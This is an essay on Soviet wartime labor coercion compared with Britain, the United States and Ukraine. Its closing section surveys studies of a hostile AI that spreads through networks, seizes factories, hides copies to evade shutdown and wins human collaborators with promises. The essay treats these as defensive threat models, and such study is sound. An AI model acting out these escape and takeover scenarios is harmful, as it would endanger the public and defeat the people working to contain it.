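Lyall and Zhukov estimate that three more soldiers died for every two fewer who fled. This ratio is doubtful because the missing and the dead are both measured as shares of total losses. When fewer men go missing, the dead make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. An earlier draft of the paper (2023) reports that 12 percent of the average division's losses were missing and 40 percent were killed. If the men who no longer went missing simply stayed with their divisions, the share killed would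 rise by about 0.6 percentage points with no additional deaths.

Lyall and Zhukov also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in autumn 1941. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers, while the 90th had one.

| October 1941 | 168th Division | 90th Division |
|---|---|---|
| Killed, share of losses | 33.9% | 18.9% |
| Captured, share of losses | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| Soldiers with medals for bravery | 1.8% | 5.0% |

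The 168th attacked repeatedly, often without artillery support, and slowed the German advance while taking heavy losses. The 90th recorded only one counterattack in six weeks, and many of its soldiers slipped away at night. The 90th's higher share of medals is poor evidence of its value as a unit, since many of its men were fighting to escape encirclement.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Lyall and Zhukov examined 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer missing soldiers, but they lost a larger share of their initial strength and suffered more casualties for each one they inflicted. Countries that used such detachments won 28 percent of their wars and lost 42 percent, compared with 37 percent won and 30 percent lost for countries that did not.

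Lyall and Zhukov warn that these are not causal estimates, because armies that are already losing may turn to blocking detachments in desperation. A similar problem arises within the Red Army because the NKVD sent more officers to units it expected to flee, but this would tend to hide some of the deterrent effect. The conclusion that coercion reduced flight is therefore fairly safe, and much safer than the conclusion that it made armies lose wars.

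The deterrent effect was probably weaker in factories than in the army, where NKVD officers and blocking companies were stationed close behind the soldiers. A worker could leave on a day off, and the police then had to search a whole region for him. Stopping a soldier from deserting also helped the war effort more than stopping a worker from leaving, since a runaway worker often took a job at another plant.

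The loss of initiative probably mattered less on a production line than in battle, because someone who repeats a few movements all day has little chance to show initiative. Engineers and managers had to improvise when coal or parts failed to arrive, so fear could have done more harm among them. But many broke the rules anyway, for example by hiding runaway workers from the police.

Prewar terror may have made wartime threats more effective. Lyall and Zhukov found that NKVD officers did more to reduce captures in units whose soldiers had greater exposure to the repression of 1936–38. Workers may have reacted the same way, especially after the mass convictions under the June 1940 decree. If so, the same laws might frighten people less under a government without such a past.

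### Testing each practice

The table lists a judgment on each main practice, based on Soviet conditions in 1942. A practice that was neither necessary nor helpful only accompanied the rise in output.

| Practice | Was it necessary? | Effect on arms output |
|---|---|---|
| State control of the harvest | Probably | Large gain |
| Compulsory overtime | Possibly | Gain, shrinking as workers grew weaker |
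| Labor draft | Probably, for remote and heavy work | Gain, but smaller than the totals suggest |
| Prison for leaving a job | Unproven | Probably a small gain |
| Penalties for absence and lateness | Unlikely | Little or none |
| Cuts to workers' bread | Unlikely | Small gain at best |
| Prison labor | Unlikely, except at remote sites | Small gain |
| Deportation of the Volga Germans | No | Probably a loss |

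Overtime is a difficult case because workers might have accepted longer hours without a decree. The government needed the extra hours at once, in the summer of 1941, when national feeling was still uncertain. But that was also when workers who wanted to stop the German advance had the strongest reasons to work long days.

The timing makes it less likely that the harshest labor laws caused the surge in arms production. Production rose to a high level within months of the invasion and stayed there. By the end of 1941, the labor draft had barely begun, and the decree on labor desertion was a few days old. The threat of punishment can work before courts carry it out, and the June 1940 decree was already in force, but the state punished most deserters after output had risen.

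A rough calculation suggests how much the penalties for leaving could have contributed. The iron and steel industry was losing 6.6 percent of its workers a month just before the June 1940 decree, while Combine 179, the Novosibirsk ammunition works, lost about 1.7 percent a month to illegal departures in 1943. If, without penalties, the combine had lost workers at the higher rate, and had lost two months of labor with each departure while it found and trained a replacement, it would have been short of about another 10 percent of its workforce at any time.

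That would have been a serious loss, but it is small compared with a tripling of arms output. The calculation leans toward a larger effect in one way, because it attributes the whole difference in turnover to the penalties. But it may still be too low, because there were few replacements left by 1943, and if runaways had gone home to their villages for good, plants could have remained short of people for much longer. In a year when the economy was close to collapse, losing even a tenth of the workforce might have mattered.

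Without the prisoners' labor, the army would have had less ammunition. Releasing them need not have caused the same loss, since most could have done similar work as free people.

This test supports the premise that the recovery required an extreme diversion of labor and consumption better than it supports the premise about coercion, though not completely. Harrison argues that the government took too much from the civilian economy in 1942. Output of steel, fuel and power fell so far that arms plants constantly risked standing idle. A slightly smaller diversion might therefore have produced as many weapons with less risk.

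Coercion achieved much of the diversion of labor and food to the war, but its most important forms were not unique to Soviet factories. The largest shift of labor was into the army, mainly through military conscription, which the other major powers also used. Control of the harvest was more distinctive, and it fed both the soldiers and the people who armed them. Laws against leaving or missing work affected far more factory workers directly, but there is much less evidence that the country needed them to arm itself.

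## Compulsory labor in democracies, in the Second World War and now

The pessimistic argument also claims that present-day societies could not, or would not, mobilize as the Soviet Union did. Britain in the Second World War is a first test of this claim. Its government answered to Parliament, yet took legal powers over workers almost as wide as Stalin's.

### British labor controls

Parliament created most of these powers on 22 May 1940, when it passed an emergency act in a single day as the German army reached the Channel. Lord Moyne, a minister, later reminded the House of Lords that the act put everyone, whatever their age or sex, at the Crown's disposal, along with their services and property (Hansard, 1941). A regulation issued the same day let the Minister of Labour order people to do any work they were capable of.

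The minister, Ernest Bevin, was a trade union leader who disliked compulsion. For the rest of 1940 he told labor offices to look for volunteers first. They could order someone into a job only if unions and employers had agreed on the wages and the area had suitable lodgings and food. These conditions slowed recruitment, but they also stopped the state from sending people where nobody could house them, a constant problem in the Soviet labor draft.

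According to *Manpower*, a chapter of the official history of the British war economy, a committee under William Beveridge estimated that the armed forces and munitions industries would need more than 8.5 million men by the end of 1941. They had employed little more than 3 million in June 1939. The committee proposed to fill part of the gap with 1.69 million more women. Britain had 17.25 million women and girls aged 14 to 64, of whom 6.5 million had paid work. Only 2.5 million of the rest were single or widowed, so the government also had to recruit married women.

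Bevin introduced the Essential Work Order on 5 March 1941. In the workplaces it covered, a local ministry official called a National Service officer had to approve resignations and dismissals. Employers had to pay a guaranteed wage and meet welfare standards, and workers could appeal to a local board. Such orders eventually covered about 8.5 million people, more than the seven million whom the Soviet decree of December 1941 bound to their jobs.

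The Ministry of Labour tightened the rules in 1942. Women aged 20 to 30 could get jobs only through labor offices or approved agencies, and from April officials had a faster procedure for dealing with absence and persistent lateness (Ministry of Labour Gazette, 1942).

Britain made women liable to conscription in December 1941, starting with single women and childless widows aged 20 to 30, who could choose between the women's services, civil defense and certain jobs in industry. Women could be assigned to combat units only if they volunteered, and they had the same right as men to object on grounds of conscience. UK Parliament's *National Service Act 1941* says the government later included married women. The cabinet had decided to leave them out, so this probably refers to orders to take civilian work, which some wives did receive.

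The coal mines were short of men too, and few people wanted to work in them. From December 1943 the ministry regularly drew a digit at random, and young men due for military service whose registration numbers ended in that digit went to the mines instead. Nearly 48,000 "Bevin Boys" served in the pits, including some who had chosen mining over the army. Many hated it, but the draw selected men regardless of social class.

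### How many people Britain prosecuted

At first the ministry rarely prosecuted anyone. By September 1941 it had prosecuted 47 people for refusing work it had ordered them to do, according to Bevin in Hansard (1941). By late November, 1,265,036 women born between 1917 and 1920 had registered for war work, and Hansard records prosecutions of four women under 25 for disobeying orders. At the end of 1941 Bevin reported only seven prosecutions for leaving a job covered by the Essential Work Order (Hansard, 1942).

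Prosecutions then became more common. The total for all the new labor offenses had reached 4,160 by the end of June 1942, according to another answer in Hansard (1942). By the end of August 1944 the ministry had prosecuted 29,677 men, 8,179 women and 173 employers, and courts had sent 2,137 of the men, 371 of the women and none of the employers to prison. Bevin, who gave these figures in Hansard (1944), estimated that courts dismissed no more than two cases in a thousand.

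These numbers are far smaller than the Soviet ones, although the two countries had similar numbers of people in waged work. Britain had 17.4 million people in industry and services in June 1941, and the Soviet Union had 18.4 million in waged and salaried jobs at the start of 1943. Soviet courts passed about 4.4 million sentences under the two labor decrees from 1942 to 1944, more than a hundred times the number of British prosecutions up to August 1944.

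British sentences were also much shorter. In November 1943 a Doncaster court jailed a miner, John Brown, for four months, the South Yorkshire Times reported in *Prison For Absentee* (1943). Brown had missed 120 shifts and left the pit to deal in scrap. A Soviet miner who did the same would have faced at least five years.

Coal mining gives the closest comparison with Soviet runaways. A member of Parliament said that 2,100 miners left without permission in 1945. The ministry took 756 people to court for this offense that year, and Hansard records that 479 were fined and 88 went to prison. If these cases all concerned men who left in 1945, about one runaway in 24 went to prison. The rough estimate for workers who left the Uralmash plant in 1942 was one in six, and their sentences were far longer.

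Yet very few British miners ran away. Coal mining employed roughly 700,000 people, so the 2,100 were about 0.3 percent of the workforce. In 1943, a fifth of the workers at Combine 179, the Novosibirsk ammunition works, ran away. Fear of punishment cannot explain why British miners were so much more likely to stay. Most lived at home with their families and had enough to eat, unlike many of the combine's workers.

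British workers did resist in other ways, mainly by striking. According to Hansard (1966), the wartime ban on strikes led to 109 prosecutions involving 6,281 workers. Seventy cases ended in convictions and fines, and only one of these also led to prison sentences. The Ministry of Labour Gazette reported that about 15,000 workers took part in work stoppages in February 1942, and that some 28,000 working days were lost. That is less than two days per worker involved, and a small fraction of the hours worked in the country that month.

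Other democracies used similar controls. New Zealand's labor rules covered about 255,000 workers in essential undertakings, and its government brought 1,334 prosecutions between January 1942 and March 1946, or about one for every 190 workers.

### Whether mild penalties were enough

By June 1941 Britain had 2.65 million more people in work or uniform than two years earlier. The number of women in the munitions industries had more than doubled, from 506,000 to 1.1 million. The Essential Work Order was only three months old, and the conscription of women would not begin for another six months. Industrial compulsion therefore contributed only a little to this early growth, most of which came from military conscription, wages, patriotism and the hiring of unemployed people.

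But Bevin changed his mind about compulsion because there were no longer enough volunteers. Isolated munitions factories could not get the women they wanted, and many workers changed jobs in search of higher pay or to escape the bombing. The British case is evidence that a democracy fighting a total war needs some power to assign people to jobs, and can use it without mass imprisonment.

The threat of a fine or a few months in prison may have influenced far more people than the courts punished, but the Ministry of Information's wartime social surveys suggest that women worried more about other things. Only 3 percent of women interviewed mentioned being tied to one employer as a drawback of war work. They were more concerned about looking after the home, children and health. A March 1941 report by the Ministry of Information (1941) found women eager to help but confused by publicity that ran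 ahead of the government's plans. The government could probably recruit some of these women more easily with a nursery, or a shift that ended before the shops closed, than with a summons.

People had reason to think the burden was shared more fairly than in most wars. One-fifth of the women the ministry interviewed thought people could evade national service, but they had no special grievance against any of the groups the interviewers asked about, including the idle rich.

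### Wealth, food and the Channel

Britain devoted about half of its national income to the war at the peak, not far below the Soviet share of 61 percent in 1942. British consumption per head fell by only about 15 percent, compared with about 40 percent in the Soviet Union. The average British diet stayed close to 3,000 calories a day, and bread was not rationed during the war.

Much of the difference came from wealth. British output per head was roughly three times the Soviet level in 1940. If Soviet output per head was 100 units, the war left 39 for everything else in 1942. Britain, with 300 units, would have had about 150 left after spending half on the war. This ignores imports, American aid and Britain's sales of overseas assets, all of which helped Britain further. A government with so much left over can offer workers decent food and housing as well as threaten them, and has less reason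 to use threats.

Britain also kept its territory. Its working population grew by 1.6 million between June 1939 and June 1941, while the Soviet working population fell by 32 million between 1940 and 1942. Bombing killed tens of thousands of British civilians and destroyed many homes, but no army captured the coalfields or the best farmland. Britain had more time, too. It introduced conscription for women more than two years after the war began, whereas the Soviet Union had to rebuild its arms industry within months.

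British planning may have helped as well. In March 1941 Winston Churchill, the prime minister, capped the size of the army, at first at 2,195,000 men, so that it could not keep taking workers from industry. Harrison thinks the Soviet government took too much from its civilian economy in 1942, and a cap is one way to avoid that. The Soviet Union would have found it much harder to set one with German troops approaching Moscow.

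A democracy can assign millions of people to jobs, bind them there and still keep their consent, as Britain did, provided it can feed and house them. But the British case doesn't prove that mild penalties would have been enough in the Soviet Union in 1942.

### The United States without a labor draft

The United States armed itself and many of its allies without passing a general labor draft. The Army and Navy wanted one, and early in 1945 they backed the May-Bailey bill, which would have let local draft boards move men aged 18 to 45 into war jobs, including men unfit for military service. Time reported that they most feared a letdown at home once the war in Europe ended, when many soldiers would still have to fight Japan.

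The National Association of Manufacturers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, both big union federations and the main farm groups all opposed the bill, and the Senate Military Affairs Committee "smothered" it, in Time's word. The senators preferred a bill that left the problem to the War Manpower Commission, the civilian agency already in charge of it. The commission had some power of its own, and had moved well-paid brewery workers into munitions plants in Allentown, Pennsylvania.

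The military draft also pushed some men to stay in war plants, because a man with an essential job could have his call-up deferred. But most workers came for the wages. The United States had about eight million unemployed people in 1940, its factories were out of the enemy's reach, and civilian consumption as a whole did not fall during the war. Several percent of the manufacturing workforce quit each month. American industry could withstand this turnover, which Soviet planners would have considered a disaster.

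Congress refused the labor draft in 1945, when victory was in sight, so its refusal is weak evidence of what it would have done if the country had been losing. The American case is better evidence that a rich, secure country may never need such a law.

### What present law permits

International law still allows a government to compel civilians to work during a war. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), bans forced labor with several exceptions. One is work required in an emergency, meaning war or any disaster that endangers the existence or well-being of the population. Another is prison labor, but only if a court has convicted the prisoner, a public authority supervises the work, and the prisoner is not hired out to a private company.

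A second ILO treaty, the Abolition of Forced Labour Convention of 1957, is stricter about the purposes of forced labor. It forbids forced labor as a means of labor discipline, as a punishment for striking, and as a means of racial, social, national or religious discrimination. It has no emergency clause of its own.

Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, similarly bans forced labor but excludes military service, normal civic obligations and "any service exacted in case of an emergency or calamity". In wartime a state may also suspend parts of the convention, as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend the bans on slavery, servitude, torture and inhuman treatment.

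Germany's constitution allows wartime labor conscription. Under Article 12a, the state can require civilian defense work, including supplying the armed forces, from men who are liable for military service but have not been called up. It can do so only in a state of defense, which the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must declare by a two-thirds majority. The state can assign women aged 18 to 55 only to health services and military hospitals, and only if there are too few volunteers. If volunteers cannot meet the need for workers, it can also restrict the right of Germans to leave their jobs. So a German parliament could lawfully do something much like the first half of the December 1941 decree.

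National emergency laws vary widely. Finland's Emergency Powers Act lets the government impose a duty to work on residents aged 18 to 67 and restrict their right to quit. Under Britain's far weaker Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, ministers cannot introduce military conscription, ban strikes, or create an offense that carries more than three months in prison. Parliament would have to pass a new law to bring back Bevin's powers, like the one it passed in a day in 1940.

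The table applies these rules to the main Soviet practices.

| Soviet practice | Position of a European democracy at war |
|---|---|
| Assigning civilians to jobs | Lawful under an emergency law |
| Forbidding defense workers to quit | Lawful while the emergency lasts |
| Five to eight years' imprisonment for quitting, often after a trial in absence | Very hard to defend as strictly necessary |
| Prison labor | Lawful after conviction by a court |
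| Cutting the bread of hungry workers | No specific rule, but deliberate starvation is inhuman treatment |
| Conscripting an ethnic group into guarded camps | Unlawful |

Legal bans can fail when a population is frightened. In 1942 the United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from the West Coast and held them in camps. Some left the camps temporarily to harvest sugar beet on farms that were short of labor. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. Later courts and governments have disowned it, and the treaties above are all newer or stronger than anything that protected those families, but a democracy under attack might still do what its laws forbid.

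### What people tell pollsters

In peacetime polls, many people in rich democracies seem unwilling to fight for their country. In late 2023 Gallup International asked about a thousand people in each of 45 countries whether they would be willing to fight for their country if it went to war. Worldwide, 52 percent said yes, compared with only 32 percent in the European Union. In the summer of 2025 the German institute Forsa asked about a thousand Germans whether they would take up arms themselves if Germany were attacked. Only 16 percent said they definitely would, and another 22 percent said probably.

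Such answers are poor predictions. It is easy to tell an interviewer that one would fight, and some people who say yes would hide when the call-up arrived. Others say no because they are imagining a war far away, or one their own government started, and would feel differently with missiles landing on their town. Neither poll asked about civilian work, and someone who would refuse to carry a rifle might readily work ten hours a day in a factory or a hospital.

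Survey answers about willingness to fight can quickly go out of date, as they did in Ukraine. In December 2021 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians what they would do if Russian forces intervened in their town, and about a third said they would resist with weapons. When Russia invaded two months later, so many people volunteered that recruiting offices turned some away. In January 2026 the defense minister told parliament that two million Ukrainians were evading mobilization.

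### Workers and soldiers in Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine is the closest present-day case to the Soviet one. It lost territory and factories, and millions of people fled the country. Its GDP fell by about 29 percent in 2022, compared with a Soviet fall of a third between 1940 and 1942. It spends roughly a third of GDP on the war, and foreign partners pay for much of its civilian budget. Its democracy is under strain, since martial law has prevented national elections.

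Ukrainian law permits compulsory civilian work under martial law. The authorities can assign able-bodied people to defense work and emergency repairs unless they already have a defense or other critical job. The work is paid, and a worker's regular employer must keep their job open. This power has played a small part compared with the military draft.

Ukraine directs male workers mainly by exempting them from the army. Companies with "critical" status can "book" some of their employees, who then cannot be drafted. The economy minister, Oleksii Sobolev, said in Ukrinform's *Over 1.3M workers currently exempted from mobilization in Ukraine* that the number of booked workers moved between about 1.1 and 1.3 million for several years. He also gave a figure of 1.37 million in thepublic.info's *Bookings in Ukraine*, and said that critical enterprises generate 60 percent of tax revenue.

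An exemption from military service binds a worker to his job without any law against quitting. If he leaves the job, he loses the exemption and the army can call him up. This is coercion in the sense that it threatens him with a loss, but the state does not need courts to convict him or police to search forests for him. American draft deferments worked in much the same way.

An obvious weakness of the method is that men will take a job for the exemption alone. The prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, told parliament about an energy company's contractor with 100 exempt employees, only 20 of whom worked directly for the energy company. Shakhova (2026), in *Ukraine's plan to tighten military exemptions draws fire from lawmakers, businesses*, reports his example and the dispute that followed. The government was reportedly planning to let defense and energy companies exempt only 85 percent of their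 workers, down from 100 percent. On 16 October, 63 members of parliament registered a resolution calling on the government to reverse the changes.

The drone maker Ukrspecsystems warned that a cut in draft exemptions would delay defense orders and drive away job applicants. The concern about applicants suggests how much the industry depends on the exemption to recruit. If 15 percent of a drone plant's workers could be drafted, anyone considering a job there would have to wonder whether they would be among them.

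The government went ahead in a modified form. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Tens of thousands of Ukrainian businesses could lose critical status* (2026) describes new rules adopted on 23 October and quotes Koretskyi, who said in early December that exemptions had been growing by tens of thousands a month and that "tomorrow there will be no one left to draft". The cancellations are due to start on 15 December, according to УНН's *С 15 декабря десятки тысяч украинцев потеряют бронирование от мобилизации* (2026). Zoria's *Thousands of Ukrainian workers to lose deferments* (2026) reports that Kyiv is calling for "soft coercion" into the army.

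Koretskyi's alarm is hard to reconcile with Sobolev's figures. A net increase of 30,000 exemptions a month would add 360,000 in a year, more than the gap between the lowest and highest totals Sobolev reports. Many of the new exemptions probably replace expired ones, or else the surge is very recent.

The power to grant exemptions is also political. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that the Culture Ministry has taken critical status away from 19 firms, including the New Voice itself and another news outlet, Ukrainska Pravda. A government that can send a newspaper's staff to the front can put pressure on its critics in a way it could not in peacetime, even if there may be a good case for drafting journalists before electricians.

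### Evasion and desertion

ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's army has about a million members and that some of its units are at half strength. Ukraine has about 6.8 million men aged 25 to 59. If the army, the exempt workers and the two million evaders were all men in this age group, they would make up almost two-thirds of it. The rest include disabled men, wounded veterans and others who cannot serve. The calculation is rough, because some evaders are probably abroad or outside the age range, but it shows why the government keeps revisiting the exemptions.

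Sources describe the figure of two million differently. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the new defense minister, said in January that two million people were wanted for evading mobilization, according to The Kyiv Independent's *2 million Ukrainians evading mobilization, another 200,000 soldiers AWOL* (2026). Sobolev speaks of roughly two million people who have not updated their military registration data. If these are the same people, many may have broken a paperwork rule without receiving a call-up. Some surely have jobs, perhaps unofficial ones, so they are still part of the economy.

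Desertion is a more serious sign. Fedorov said in January that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, about one for every five in the army. Press24's *Во Украина има 200.000 принудно отсутни војници* (2026) reports that in August, after he had lost his post, he put the number at more than 200,000 and said the problem should be the first priority of mobilization reform. Deserters face up to 12 years in prison, but the threat has evidently not been enough to stop desertion. Prosecutors have opened nearly 290,000 criminal cases for leaving a unit without permission, according to the Kyiv Post.

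Ukraine's government has turned to rewards and better treatment. In June it introduced higher pay for infantry and fixed-term contracts, and soldiers who complete one get at least six months away from duty, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine's army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion* (2026). Leadership also seems to matter. Ukraine's 53rd Brigade was recording up to 380 absences a month in spring 2026, before new commanders improved recruitment and retention, according to its commander in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026). He was describing his own success, but the pattern resembles that in Soviet factories, where workers were more likely to run from plants that treated them badly.

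Civilian employers are short of workers too. In April 2026 Ukraine's government approved employment reforms meant to match people with jobs (Ministry of Economy, *Government Holds "Labour Cabinet" Meeting and Approves Package of Decisions*, 2026). Britain conscripted women for industry in its third year of war, but Ukraine has not, though millions of women remain outside its labor market. It also does not draft men under 25. The state could do either, since martial law would let it assign women to civilian work and parliament could lower the draft age.

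### Could not, or would not

Several facts support the view that a present-day democracy could not mobilize on the Soviet scale. Its population is much older than the Soviet Union's was. The median age in the European Union is about 45, so there are fewer young adults and more people who depend on their care. Few governments keep a list of who could do which job in a war, and Ukraine's experience shows that even military registers go out of date. Most food passes through private companies that hold small stocks, and governments have no ration cards ready to issue. Finland is unusual in storing enough grain for at least six months.

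However, governments can create powers and offices faster than this argument assumes. Britain wrote the law in a day and built most of the administration within about 18 months, using paper records. A modern government already has tax, health and social insurance data on almost everyone. An older population is also less of a handicap when machines do most of the lifting. Farming employed more than half of the Soviet working population in 1940 but employs only a few percent in most rich countries today, so a much smaller share of workers would have to stay on the land to grow food. These advantages depend on electricity and working computers, which a hostile AI might attack.

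The argument that democracies would not compel labor today rests mainly on Ukraine. An enemy occupies Ukrainian towns, yet in the fifth year of the war large numbers of men still hide from recruiters or leave their units. Members of parliament and businesses have fought attempts to send exempt workers to the army. If Ukraine cannot fill its infantry under these conditions, it is fair to doubt that Germany or Italy would do better.

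Ukrainians who refuse to serve are mostly refusing to go to the front line with no clear date for coming home. There is little sign that they refuse to make weapons. Arms plants attract men partly because the work keeps them out of the trenches, and Ukraine's drone industry has become one of the most inventive in the world. The country has also kept about a million people in its armed forces for longer than the Soviet Union fought Germany, without labor camps, mass convictions of workers or hunger in its factory towns.

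Democracies would therefore not adopt the cruelest Soviet practices, but they probably would mobilize labor. Britain assigned workers and tied them to their jobs on a Soviet scale, with public consent, and Ukraine keeps its arms plants staffed under invasion. But both had outside help, and neither had to devote three-fifths of a collapsing economy to the war. No democracy has yet had to ask its workers to keep going on 2,000 calories a day, so it is unknown whether they would agree.

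## Whether an attack by a hostile AI would change the answer

A democracy attacked by a hostile AI would have to ask that much of its workers only if the war resembled that of 1942. Most people who have studied how to resist such an AI imagine a shorter conflict, in which switching machines off is more urgent than building weapons. Their work gives little support to the premise that defense would require another Soviet mobilization, but it doesn't refute it, because it is mostly about technical measures.

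### What studies of a rogue AI assume

Much of this work comes from RAND, an American research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers for two hours. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the game, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

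The players wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could. They asked for secure communications, backup systems and a plan. Smith and colleagues list seven questions on which the players' decisions depended, and none concerns finding workers or making more weapons. This may only reflect the setup, since a government would not draft factory workers in the first week of a cyberattack.

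In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, another RAND researcher, examines three ways the United States could attack an AI that had spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and using specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or crowd it out. He finds none of them reliable. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations and would cripple the power and computing that people might need to keep fighting. He also assumes the AI can survive without human maintainers, so people could not defeat it by refusing to work.

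Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, looks further ahead to a response in which authorities would first contain the AI by cutting off what it depends on, possibly including data centers, networks, robots, factories and power. They would then have to eliminate it before restoring those systems, because a hidden copy could restart once the networks returned. The surest method would be to keep part of the shutdown in place indefinitely, but this would be extremely costly, and people would have to do much of the work that machines had done.

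### Whether arms production still needs mass labor

Arms makers today face several shortages, especially of skilled workers. In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on the seven companies building the Navy's battle-force ships. None was in a position to meet the Navy's delivery goals, according to *The Skills Behind the Arsenal* (NOLIGARCHY.US, 2026). Shipbuilders struggled to hire and keep welders, pipefitters and machinists, partly because new workers could earn similar pay in easier jobs. The yards also had aging equipment and problems with suppliers.

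Munitions plants face similar limits. Andersen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America’s Munitions Ramp* that deliveries depend on suppliers several tiers below the main contractors. Peck (2026) reports in *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* that a government watchdog found manufacturing problems were disrupting the US Army's plans to make more 155-mm howitzer shells. However, in *US industrial base is becoming stronger for wartime production, study finds*, Peck (2026) describes an industry that is getting better prepared for a major war.

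Compulsion could solve only part of this problem. If shipyard welders have left for jobs stocking shelves, as the title of *The Navy's Missing Welders Are Stocking Shelves* (Gilroy 2026) says, a wartime government could order them back, or probably get them back by paying more. But an order can't supply welders who were never trained. Soviet managers could stand a 14-year-old on two boxes at a lathe, but a missile plant probably has far fewer jobs that a 14-year-old could learn in a week.

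The need for labor could grow again if governments had to switch off automated systems. No study seems to have measured by how much, so the following is inference. Suppose the affected industries employ 20 percent of all workers, and each of those workers produces half as much without automation. Maintaining output would take another 20 percent of the workforce, or one in four of the people who work elsewhere. That shift would be large, though smaller than the Soviet shift into war work between 1940 and 1942.

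Extra people are useful only where they can do the machines' work by hand. They could sort parcels, guard substations, care for patients and pick vegetables, but they could not make computer chips. Many factories have also scrapped the manual machine tools that earlier generations used.

Some workers would be almost impossible to replace. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of what the staff know is not written down. A government at war with an AI would need these workers' ingenuity, which is hard to get by threatening them.

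### How long a conflict would last

The Soviet labor draft took about half a year to get going. In the RAND exercise, AI agents were taking over factories one week after the first attack. A war decided that quickly would end before a labor draft got going.

Containing the AI might take longer than the fighting. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another exercise, in Washington, whose players agreed to unplug all the world's servers. This took a few months, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players concluded that they had lost. The results of such games depend on what their designers and players believe about AI, so the games are weak evidence of how fast a real conflict would move.

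The length of a war would also depend on whether the AI needed human labor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI will more likely than not be able to run the mines, factories and power plants it needs without human labor within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He expects that a decade or more before then, an AI could run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He thinks it would need perhaps tens of millions of them.

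An AI in that position would also have to pay, persuade or threaten its workers, and they could harm it by leaving, hiding or working badly. Soviet experience is encouraging, because even a police state could not find most of its runaways. This is also inference, and an AI might be much better than the NKVD at finding people.

The table shows four ways a conflict could go, inferred from these studies and the Soviet case.

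| Course of the conflict | Work people would have to do | Resemblance to 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wins within weeks | Too little time for labor to matter | Almost none |
| People contain it and restore systems within weeks | Emergency repairs and food deliveries | Slight, closer to a natural disaster |
| Networks stay off for months or years | Running farms, transport, power and hospitals with few computers, and replacing hardware | Strong for the labor draft, weak for arms production |
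| A long war against an AI that controls territory and factories | All of that, plus mass arms production | Strong |

The premise about AI is plausible only for the last two. The AI would have to be strong enough to avoid being contained quickly, but not strong enough to win quickly. Even then, stockpiled weapons might matter more than new ones at first. Tang (2026) argues in *America Isn't Running Out of Missiles. It's Running Out of Factories* that American industry needs years to replace what a war can use up in months.

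### Food and payments without trusted software

Gruetzemacher warns that a digital outage lasting days could severely disrupt supply chains or break them completely. He thinks food is the easiest place to start preparing, but says no state has acted on the research into feeding people after such a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists backup infrastructure and human control of critical functions among the ways to withstand AI failures.

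A government relying on paper records and trucks could probably move enough flour to feed a city. About 570 grams of flour contains 2,000 calories, so a city of 10 million people would need 5,700 tons a day, or about 230 truckloads of 25 tons each. It would be harder to find out which warehouses held grain, get fuel to the drivers and keep the mills powered.

The Soviet Union was able to ration food with paper cards, but its government already owned the shops and mills. A democracy whose banks were offline would have to take food from private companies in exchange for written promises to pay.

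Employers might also pay their staff in meals if bank transfers stopped. Workers would then depend on one manager for both their job and their food, as they did in the Urals in 1942, although nobody had planned it. To avoid this coercion, a government would have to give everyone a basic ration regardless of where they worked.

### Offers to people who cooperate

An enemy that wanted to kill everyone would have nothing to offer, and people would have every reason to fight it together. Hitler came close to being such an enemy in Russia, but an AI could avoid his mistake by promising food, safety or power to people who helped it.

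*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems declare themselves the new government. A minority of people, but more than a few percent, accept their rule. These supporters fight the rest of humanity and win with the AIs' help. The AIs later kill the survivors too.

In the invented example based on Harrison's model, serving the war effort after heavy losses was worth 7 − 7n and defecting was worth 12 − 30n + 24n², where n is the share of people who defect. The war effort was stable with 33 percent defecting. If such an offer adds 1 to the payoff from defecting, that payoff becomes 13 − 30n + 24n². The two payoffs would be equal when 24n² − 23n + 6 = 0, which has no real solution because 23² is less than 4 × 24 × 6. Defecting is then better however many others do it, so the war effort collapses.

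Before the losses, when serving was worth 10 − 10n, the same offer would have raised the stable share of defectors only from 12 to 20 percent. If people thought there was only an even chance that the AI would keep its word, the offer would be worth 0.5. The damaged war effort would then just survive, with 46 percent defecting, short of the 50 percent that would cause collapse.

People would have good reasons to doubt a hostile AI's promises. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AIs and humans would find it especially hard to make agreements that either side could trust. An AI that was growing stronger might need human helpers this year but not next year. A government could point this out, but a parent with hungry children might still take food from an enemy who would probably betray them later.

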